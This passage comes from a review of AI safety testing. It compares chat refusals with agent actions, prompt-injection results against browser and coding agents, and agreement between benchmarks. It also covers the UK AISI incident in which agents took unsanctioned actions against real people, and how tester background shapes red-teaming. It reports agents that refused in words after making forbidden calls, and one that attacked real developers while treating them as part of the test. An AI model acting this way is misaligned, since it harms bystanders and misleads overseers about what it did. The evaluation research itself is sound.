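| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

These models clearly had the knowledge to identify the harm in most of the surveillance scenarios. But the analysis prompt stated that there was a harm to find. A person asked to list the dangers of a plan may notice things they would have missed if asked only to improve it, and the same could be true of a model. Surveillance is also often legal, so developers may not have trained models to refuse requests for help with it.

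Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own safeguards. Rates of harmful help were far lower, averaging 16.4% for scientific fraud and 9.4% for surveillance, but these were still the two worst domains. Claude Opus 4.7 gave harmful help only 0.2% of the time across all seven domains. A large gap between domains in older open models therefore doesn't imply an equally large gap in the best current models.

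SoSBench provides indirect evidence that lack of knowledge isn't the main reason models respond unsafely. GPT-4.1 rated only 9.8% of the prompts as needing professional or highly specialised knowledge to recognise the key concepts, yet it responded unsafely to 50.3%. However, a model can recognise a hazardous substance without recognising a harmful purpose, especially when the request looks innocent.

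Measurements inside models also suggest that a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions representing harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar pattern in other model families. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested requests in unfamiliar scripts and found that models failed to refuse 82% of the harmful requests whose meaning they could recover, although recovering the meaning roughly doubled the chance of a refusal.

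Some failures do look like errors of judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-R1 all refused SciHazard's harmless questions more often than its dangerous ones, which suggests they were reacting partly to alarming words. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), researchers asked some agents whether a forbidden item was allowed before the agents released it, and most said it was.

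On balance, the evidence suggests that when models help with familiar wrongs, such as scientific fraud and surveillance, they do so despite having the knowledge to recognise the harm. When a technical question is innocently worded, there is still a serious possibility that they don't recognise the danger. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) offers a better way to distinguish these explanations, by judging separately whether each response shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it refuses. Its judge can also identify "blind" refusals, in which a model declines without showing that it knows why. Applying this method to SoSBench's prompts could show how often models warn about a danger and then help anyway, although a model might recognise a hazard without mentioning it.

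## Do chat tests predict how agents behave?

A chatbot that fails a safety test produces harmful text, while an agent that fails may send a confidential file, move money or delete a database. Chat tests are much easier to build than agent tests, but the evidence suggests that refusing a request in conversation only partly predicts refusing to carry it out. When one model refused in its final reply, it had usually made the forbidden tool call already. Another resisted every hand-written attack in one set of browser tests but gave in every time to a different attack in a coding tool.

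### What an agent test has to sample

Each item in an agent test is a whole situation, whereas a chat test item is mostly a prompt. The table lists what an evaluator has to decide, besides the wording of the request, to test whether an office assistant will pay a fraudulent invoice.

| Element | Choice in the invoice test | How an easy choice can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Can the agent make payments or only draft them? | An agent that can't pay can't fail |
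| Starting state | Which suppliers, balances and past invoices exist? | The payment fails because the supplier isn't in the records |
| Permissions | Do large payments need a manager's approval? | A software block looks like good judgement |
| Length | Does the invoice arrive first or after fifty other jobs? | A short test can't show whether the agent forgets its instructions |
| Other parties | Can the supplier reply and press for payment? | Nobody argues with the agent |
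| Consequences | Does real money move? | The agent may treat a pretend payment as harmless |

With four options for each element, this one request would have 4,096 versions. Evaluators can't run them all, so they usually fix most elements at whatever is easiest to build. Length alone can make a large difference. If each step independently has a 1% chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is about 40%.

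### Refusing in words and in action

The most direct way to compare a model's behavior in chat and as an agent is to give it the same harmful request with and without tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes an early example. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. The rewording may explain part of the difference.

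Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether an agent's final reply matches what it did. They gave six models requests for confidential data in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Each agent had four or five simulated tools, and a program recorded any forbidden call. A second program checked whether the final reply contained a refusal and no personal data. The agent's standing instructions were neutral, told it to check that each action was authorised, or encouraged it to use tools freely. The table shows results for the harmful requests. Each figure is based on about 750 episodes.

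| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, told to check | No forbidden call, told to use tools | Forbidden call but refused in reply, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% |

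When GPT-5.2 was encouraged to use tools, it refused in 266 replies, but in 211 of those episodes (79.3%) it had also made a forbidden call. The equivalent figure for Claude was 7.2%. An evaluator who read only the replies would have counted all 266 GPT-5.2 episodes as safe. Even when instructed to check authorisation, the six models produced a total of 219 cases in which a model refused in its reply but had made a forbidden call.

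Separate refusal and harm rates don't show how often an agent refuses and completes the harm in the same episode. If an agent refuses in 60% of episodes and completes the harm in 50%, it could do both in anywhere from 10% to 50% of episodes.

The mismatches between what agents say and what they do are less alarming than they first appear. Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but the reply they score comes after all the tool calls have finished. An agent might open a record, see that it is confidential and decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that exploration is an unlikely explanation for the 167 mismatches with only one forbidden call, but an agent exploring cautiously would look once and then refuse. Opening a patient's record without permission is still a violation, though usually a less serious one than disclosing it.

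In most failures, the agents didn't refuse. With neutral instructions, every model except Claude made a forbidden call and then put personal data in its reply in 42% to 57% of episodes. The experiment had no version without tools, so it isn't clear whether a chat test would have predicted this.

GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of episodes with one set of standing instructions and 73% with another, so a single score for "GPT-5.2 as an agent" would mean little. DeepSeek seemed to become safer when the instructions encouraged it to use tools, but mainly because the share of its episodes without any tool call rose from 7% to 35%.

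Claude also made no tool calls in 74% of episodes with neutral instructions. In episodes where a model made at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. But an agent that declines a forbidden request has no reason to call a tool, so leaving out episodes without calls removes many of the correct decisions. How often each model completed legitimate tasks would better indicate whether Claude was selective or just reluctant to use tools.

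Some runs also had software that blocked forbidden calls. The block didn't measurably reduce how often the models attempted these calls, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. With neutral instructions, it did reduce disclosures of personal data, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model. A test with the block measures the safety of the whole product, and may show little about how the model would behave without it.

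### The same models in a browser and a coding tool

Agents also face prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Chat refusal tests don't cover this problem, because they test whether a model refuses a user's harmful request, and here the user's request is harmless.

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested hand-written injections on browser agents in 793 episodes. Of these, 564 were single-step tasks with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The injections succeeded in 6% to 7% of those single-step episodes, each time by getting the agent to stop work. None succeeded in the 140 episodes of longer tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Saban had excluded a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment, along with its two apparent successes.

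The 95% upper limit for 0 out of 140 is 2.6%, but the true uncertainty is larger because many episodes reused the same tasks and attacks.

Saban then tested the same two models on SkillBench, a set of hand-written attacks that target coding agents through malicious skill files, documents that tell an agent how to do a job. The most effective attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 40 attempts, and the most effective on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100. Saban concludes that developers have trained these models to resist injections in the browser, where researchers test most, and that the protection hasn't spread to coding.

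That may be right, but the two tests differ in more than the setting. They use different attacks, and a model judge scored the coding results while a program scored the browser results. A skill file is also supposed to contain instructions, whereas an agent has good reason to distrust commands on a web page.

The choice of attack mattered at least as much as the setting. Three coding attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 40 of 120 attempts, and all 40 successes came from one attack. An evaluator who used only the other two would have reported 0% for coding as well. GPT-5.4's results are better evidence of a general weakness, because six attacks succeeded against it in 66.8% of attempts overall. The browser result also depends on the items tested. When Saban replicated part of another benchmark with malicious text inside page content, the same two models tried to follow that text in 5 of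 20 episodes, though login pages stopped most of these attempts.

### Hand-written and optimised attacks

Earlier papers reported that attacks on agents that use computers succeeded 42% to 98% of the time, compared with 0% in the 793 episodes. Saban thinks the difference comes mainly from wording, because some of the earlier researchers had trained a program to find phrases that work, while the 793 episodes used imitations written by hand from the papers' descriptions. One of the trained programs succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

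But those are older models, and newer ones may be harder to attack. Saban cites Anthropic's own browser test, which makes repeated attempts at each attack. The attack success rate in that test fell from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. A simple automated search that Saban ran against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also failed in all 100 episodes, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack and cost about $10, so a determined attacker could do far more. It is plausible that optimised attacks would beat hand-written ones on these models, but nobody has yet shown it by running both on the same current model with a realistic budget.

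Outsiders can't easily settle the question by repeating the earlier experiments. Saban checked whether the target models in six papers were still available and whether the researchers had released their optimised attack text. Saban says that four of the papers used a model that has since been retired and didn't release the text, so their results can never be reproduced at full fidelity. However, Saban's own table rates two of those four as partly reproducible because some of their targets remain available. Saban had also planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target of two of the papers, but Anthropic retired it first.

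This was a check of what is available, not a rerun of the studies, so it doesn't suggest that the original figures were wrong. But it does limit what we can conclude from a new 0% result, because a model that resists an imitation might not have resisted the original.

### What forty agent benchmarks leave out

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. They classed 34 as sandboxed, meaning the agent works in an isolated environment, often with imitation tools. Four run real tools inside a sealed container, and only one uses live systems. Twenty-six give the agent a small fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that did nothing could get a perfect score. One author did the initial classification, with language models flagging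 doubtful entries, so some borderline cases could change.

Li and colleagues found no benchmark that focuses mainly on robustness. That includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a task, whether one mistake leads to worse ones, and whether the agent acts on facts it has invented. They also found none that tests what happens when an agent's software summarises a long history to save space and drops a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". This may happen to any agent that works for long enough, even without an attacker. No benchmark systematically measures how safety changes over extended use, or tracks how one agent's error spreads through a group of agents in a working product.

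Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks to find out whether the benchmarks rank models alike. The table shows five of the models, with higher figures meaning less safe behaviour.

| Model | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | AgentDojo (injection) | InjecAgent (injection) | ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to meet a target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
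| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which without ties is

W = 12S ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)].

Here m is the number of benchmarks and n the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the benchmarks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every benchmark gives the same ranking, and averages about 0.25 if the rankings on four benchmarks are unrelated. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, and conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a verdict on a model's safety.

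The AgentDojo column makes that conclusion doubtful. Every injection succeeded against three leading models on AgentDojo, and none succeeded against them on InjecAgent. Grok was the worst of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks but the best on AgentDojo. The column could be reversed, because Li and colleagues calculated it as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which would be a mistake if that score already counts successful attacks. They argue that the vulnerability is real because AgentDojo's separate workspaces mostly ranked the models alike, but a reversed scale would produce the same agreement.

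Recalculating Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, from the printed scores with a correction for ties gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, a level of agreement that would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.01). The study is weak evidence that agent benchmarks disagree in general until someone checks the direction of the scores.

Some of the disagreement remains without AgentDojo. Model rankings on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench correlate at only about 0.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out few harmful requests on AgentHarm but had the second-highest rate of breaking rules under pressure on ODCV-Bench. A test of harmful requests, the kind most like a chat refusal test, therefore seems to predict poorly whether an agent will break rules on an ordinary task.

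### Unsafe or merely unable

An agent can avoid causing harm simply because it is incompetent. GPT-4o completed none of Saban's multi-step browser tasks even without an attack, so its resistance to injections that require several correct actions would be little evidence of safety.

The test environment can cause the same confusion. In the invoice example, suppose the agent tries to pay the fraudulent supplier but the imitation database has no record of that supplier. The tool returns an error, no money moves, and the evaluator records no harm. For any such test,

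rate of completed harm = share of tasks attempted × share of attempts that work.

If an agent attempts 60 of 100 harmful tasks and missing records stop 40 of those attempts, the rate of completed harm is 20%. Once someone adds the missing records, the rate could rise to 60% without any change in the model. Evaluators can detect this problem by logging attempts separately from results and by checking that a willing agent could complete every harmful task.

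Such faults affected a 2025 exercise in which national AI institutes tested two unnamed models as agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a prompt injection in material the agent had to read, and some were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely.

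The translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, and mismatches like this caused some tools to fail. The imitation GitHub search also lacked common search commands, which the agents kept trying because they work on the real site. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks.

In this exercise, such faults could make the agents look *less* safe. The pass rate was the share of all tasks that annotators judged safe, so tasks where technical failures made safety impossible to judge lowered it. On the harmless but risky tasks, an agent that couldn't operate the tools also counted as failing. The average pass rates, about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one, therefore reflect both unsafe behaviour and inability.

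Seah and colleagues note that agents' highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, whereas some categories had reached about 99% in the institutes' earlier conversational exercise. They suggest that agents may be harder to make safe, but warn that the two exercises used different models, tasks and topics. The agents' behavior was also harder to score. One model judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. In some cases the judge passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, while the human annotator failed it.

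### Agents in other languages

English had a slight advantage in the joint exercise, with an overall pass rate of about 40%, but only the larger model did better in English than in the other languages. The institutes ran each task once per language and model, and a pass rate of 40% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Because of this uncertainty and the translation faults, the exercise can't show whether agents are less safe outside English.

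There is much better evidence that agents are less able outside English. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) machine-translated an agent benchmark into ten languages and tested seven models. The agents work in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and an automatic checker compares their actions with the correct ones. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Every model scored lower outside English, and the drop ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for one of the Qwen 3.6 models. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6%.

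The agents caused only part of that loss. Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of Claude's gap to the model, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the checker. Human reviewers agreed with 91.4% of a sample of these attributions. Claude's gap was 14 points on single attempts, which are closer to real use, so the model's share would be roughly 8 points.

A loss of ability can make an agent safer or more dangerous. In other languages, the three agents that Caciolai and colleagues studied most closely used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to make changes. For Claude, changes fell from 32.1% of calls to 29.9%. An agent that changes less has fewer chances to do damage, so a test that counted only harmful actions might make it look safer. But the linguists who read the transcripts found agents doing too much in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, where nouns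 often don't show whether they are singular or plural. An agent that deletes every matching email when the user meant one causes harm through misunderstanding, which a refusal test wouldn't detect.

Evaluators could distinguish loss of ability from greater caution by giving agents matched harmless and harmful tasks in each language. Suppose an agent completes 80% of harmless payments and 20% of fraudulent ones in English, and 60% and 15% in Hindi. Both rates are a quarter lower in Hindi. If the two kinds of task are equally difficult, loss of ability explains the whole drop, and the agent is no more cautious in Hindi.

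Li and colleagues say that no agent benchmark systematically examines how safety varies between languages. But Caciolai and colleagues cite MAPS, a benchmark that combines agent tasks in ten languages with an analysis of security.

### What sandboxed tests had not sampled

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking ability of seven models on simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and left the agents connected to the open internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

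Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts aren't reliable estimates of how often such behaviour occurs, because agents could influence each other across runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left for them in public.

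A typical sandbox has no bystanders for an agent to involve and no public place where the agent could leave something for another agent. The July runs had both by accident. Some tasks were also misconfigured so that the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break the rules, but agents sometimes did so even with the correct instructions.

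AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Years of uneventful tests on weaker models were also a convenience sample, and poor evidence about a model persistent and capable enough to try something new.

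AISI could not say in its incident report how far the agent believed its actions were real. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 pursued the most serious of the attacks. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably genuine, but still treated the people there as part of the exercise. Anthropic reports four other incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An agent that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real will be dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

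AISI is now tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. These changes protect bystanders but also remove some of the conditions that exposed the behaviour. Future tests will therefore need convincing imitations of the people and websites an agent might reach, which may be hard to build. In the joint exercise by national institutes, a few agents recognised that they were in a simulation, and one invented personal data while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly.

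## Does it matter who writes and runs the tests?

The people who test a model are a sample too. They decide what to ask, how long to keep trying and whether a response counts as unsafe, and other people might decide differently. The effect of testers' backgrounds is easy to exaggerate because most studies don't separate background from instructions, skill and time. The best evidence suggests that background modestly affects how people judge a response but has little measurable effect on whether they can draw out a failure they were told to look for. It probably matters more when testers have to decide what to look for.

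### Who does the testing

A laboratory's own staff are the easiest testers to find. They know the product and can use unreleased models, but they may share their employer's idea of what counts as a failure. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) concludes from the team's own work that automation can cover more risks but people remain crucial. Developers also contract experts in subjects such as medicine or law. Crowdworkers, who take short paid jobs online, are cheaper and available by the hundred. Competition entrants volunteer for prizes or the challenge.

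*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large study in which Anthropic used crowdworkers. All 324 red-teamers were in the US, and 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Only 115 completed a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic. Sixty were women, none was under 25, and about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether different groups made different attacks.

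About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or some 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else. A standard way to allow for such unequal contributions is

effective number of testers = 1 ÷ (sum of each tester's squared share of the attacks).

If contributions were equal within the group of 50 and within the other 274, the effective number of contributors is about 77, and any further inequality would lower it. The dataset therefore reflects the habits of far fewer people than the 324 who contributed.

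The DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas hosted a much larger exercise in August 2023. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which lists 2,244 participants, eight models and more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The summary gives no demographics, but people who attend a hacking conference are not typical users. One organiser flew in 220 students from 18 states, only about a tenth of the participants.

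According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, contestants submitted 2,702 attempts. Judges accepted 76% of those on faulty mathematics, 61% on geographic misinformation and 45% on legal misinformation. Contestants chose which attempts to submit, so these percentages aren't attack success rates. At most 16% of conversations led to a submission. If that share also held for mathematics, at most about 12% of the mathematics conversations would have produced an accepted failure.

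Later competitions changed the task. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an open-ended contest at DEF CON in 2024, in which 495 hackers tested a single model, OLMo, and were paid for showing that its documentation needed to disclose more. Gray Swan (2025) reports that entrants in a month-long contest in spring 2025 made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Competitions can buy a lot of effort for little money, but the organisers of this one had chosen the 44 harmful behaviours in advance, so the entrants searched within the organisers' sampling frame.

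### What different testers look for

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared the topics of conversations from the Anthropic study, DEF CON 2023 and their own red-teaming exercise at Google DeepMind. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. An algorithm sorted all the conversations into 20 groups by meaning. The table shows the share of each source's conversations that fell into five of these groups, calculated from the paper's counts.

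| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias, especially about women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The largest group of user complaints was almost absent from all three exercises. Users may flag answers that are merely unhelpful, so the 30.1% isn't a share of safety failures. But the near absence of these complaints suggests that red-teamers, whoever they are, rarely behave like people who just want advice.

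Most of the differences between the exercises probably come from the instructions testers were given. STAR told its testers to try to elicit stereotypes and hate speech, and they succeeded. The people, models and dates also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the testers' backgrounds.

PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, allows a better comparison. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own subjects, but some conversations had to concern their values or something controversial in their community. The team then estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected which of 22 topics people chose.

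About 11% of these estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But the instructions on what type of conversation to hold affected 21 of the 22 topics, and they seem to have influenced what people asked about more than background did. PRISM's participants weren't trying to make the models fail, so this is only indirect evidence about red-teaming.

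### Whether background helps testers find failures

STAR included an experiment on this question. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers in the US held 8,360 conversations with one model. A program assembled each tester's instructions, including which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. Members of the target group carried out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half.

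Members made the model break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%. When breaking any rule counted as a success, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups received the same kind of instructions, and a tester could be a member for one task and an outsider for the next, so differences in instructions or skill are unlikely to hide a large effect.

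A moderate effect is still possible, because the published p-value implies a 95% interval of about −1 to 13 points for the six-point difference. The instructions also told outsiders which group to target, which removed one likely advantage of background, so the experiment can't show whether outsiders would have thought to target that group themselves.

STAR separates the effect of identity from the effect of instructions, but it doesn't measure what the instructions achieved because Weidinger and colleagues didn't randomly assign some testers to open-ended instructions. Even with deliberate recruitment, the team couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted.

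### Whether background changes judgements

Group differences were clearer when people judged the responses. In STAR, annotators from the target group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (One passage in the paper gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables support 39%.) For hate speech, the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

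The two groups also seemed to apply different standards. Members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more willing to excuse a response that included a disclaimer. The higher rate among members therefore doesn't prove they were more accurate, although there is a good case for giving their view more weight when they are the ones harmed. Only 17% of the conversations had annotators from both groups, so differences between conversations may explain part of the gap.

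The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoids that problem. Its creators had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They dropped 19 people for careless work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation. Such filtering could remove sincere minority views along with careless ratings, but here it removed similar shares of Black raters (6 of 29) and white raters (5 of 30).

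In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters rated the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. An all-white panel deciding by majority would not have counted it as a failure. However, the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about seven of 350 conversations.

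Homan and colleagues studied safety ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters in the US and India and found no clear effect of race alone. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. The odds that an East Asian woman would rate a conversation as less safe were about half those for a white man, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem. But only 24 raters were East Asian, and the variation explained by the model's measured characteristics rose only from 28.1% to 29.7% when race was allowed to interact with the other characteristics. The paper gives opposite directions for the effect of age, so that result can't be used until someone checks it.

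The largest difference in DICES was between the crowd and Google's safety experts. The two groups disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations the expert said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The same responses would therefore have an unsafe rate 26 points lower with the crowd's labels than with the experts'. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so this gap probably has more to do with training and standards than with demographic identity.

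PRISM shows that groups differ in which models they like, but it doesn't show that the models' safety differs between groups. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and llama-7b seven places lower among those from Asia. Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random groups of 100 people varied considerably, so some of these differences may be noise. Participants had different conversations with different models, which makes it harder to tell whether their ratings reflect their taste or the subjects they discussed.

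### Singapore's regional exercise

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes them as mainly experts in culture and language rather than AI. This pool also came partly from institutions that were easy to reach. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants came from two universities, a language-model research centre, the national AI safety institute and a deep-learning association.

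Participants wrote as ordinary users and flagged responses they considered biased. Annotators upheld 49.2% of the 829 flags in English and 67.2% of the 1,380 in regional languages. The same people tested in both languages, so their nationality can't explain the difference. But they may have been more skilled in their own languages, and they wrote different prompts for each. Different annotators also scored the two sets, IMDA's staff for English and someone from each country for the regional languages. Like the DEF CON figures, these are shares of flagged responses, so they don't show how often the models failed.

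The exercise is more useful for showing which biases local people thought to test. Participants from India added caste, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. Participants from Vietnam wanted to test for bias against the young, because people there tend to defer to their elders. An American list of biases might include age but test only for prejudice against the old.

Local experts have blind spots too. The organisers began with nine kinds of bias, and none of the nine countries put disability or sexual orientation in its top three. Neither became a main test category, although an open category could include them. A vote on priorities tends to favour harms that most participants worry about.

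Two other public exercises took place in the US in late 2024, one of them online for NIST's ARIA programme. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers all three. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested apps, this time for leaks of private data. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warns that safeguards can fail when users switch to another script or to regional slang. Testers can only check for this if they know the script or slang.

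### Skill, time and recognising a failure

Someone could argue that a tester's skill matters more than their background. In the Anthropic study, a few people made most of the attacks, and in STAR, outsiders did about as well as members. On this view, a developer with a fixed budget should hire skilled attackers and give them more time.

The reply is that a tester can only report a failure they recognise. Roughly,

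failures reported = attempts × share that draw an unsafe response × share of those that the tester recognises.

Suppose a skilled outsider gets a biased response in 40 of 100 attempts but recognises only 10% of them, while a less skilled local gets 15 and recognises 80%. The outsider reports 4 failures and the local reports 12. If the harm is instead instructions for a bomb, both will recognise nearly every failure, so the outsider will report about 40 and the local about 15.

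The Singapore exercise produced failures that outsiders would probably miss. Thai participants gave a model a false, insulting meaning for an idiom that usually describes someone clever or experienced, and the model repeated the insult as fact. In another case, a participant asked for a story about three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Singaporeans recognised these choices as racial stereotypes, but a foreign tester might not have noticed anything wrong.

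Recognising the pattern doesn't prove that the model is biased, because assigning one name from each group at random would match the stereotypes one time in six. To show bias, someone would have to run the prompt many times with the crimes in different orders. The idea of what to check here came from local knowledge, and checking it takes the technical skill that the objection is about.

The objection is therefore strongest for harms that anyone can recognise and for tests that specify the target in advance, and weakest for open-ended searches for cultural harms. No experiment described here gave skilled outsiders and less experienced locals equal time to search without a list, which would be the most direct way to measure how much each contributes.

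### Personas played by a model

Recruiting people is slow, so evaluators increasingly ask a language model to play the user. They write a persona, such as a 58-year-old Kenyan nurse who distrusts doctors, and tell the model to write messages as that person. The details can come from census figures, the evaluator's imagination, or profiles that real people wrote about themselves, as PRISM's participants did. In an agent test, the simulated user also gets a goal and some facts, such as an order number, and replies to the agent until the task ends.

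Recorded messages can't fully replace such a user. OpenAI's simulated deployments used real messages, but the new model wrote only the next reply. The real user might have responded differently to that reply, so a longer test needs a person or a simulation to continue the conversation.

A thousand personas may vary much less than a thousand people because one model writes all their messages. Changing a persona's description may change the vocabulary and subject but leave the same patience, correct spelling and tidy explanations. Xu and colleagues found similar repetition in model-written translation tests. A model with safety training may also refuse to play an abusive user. If most of the model's training text about a group was written by outsiders, its persona from that group may be a stereotype.

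The loss of variety can be large. If the results from any two of m personas have a correlation of r because they share a model, then

effective number of users = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With 1,000 personas, the effective number is about 5 if r is 0.2 and about 91 if r is 0.01. Adding more personas barely helps in either case, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. These values of r are invented, but evaluators could estimate the real one by having several models play the same personas.

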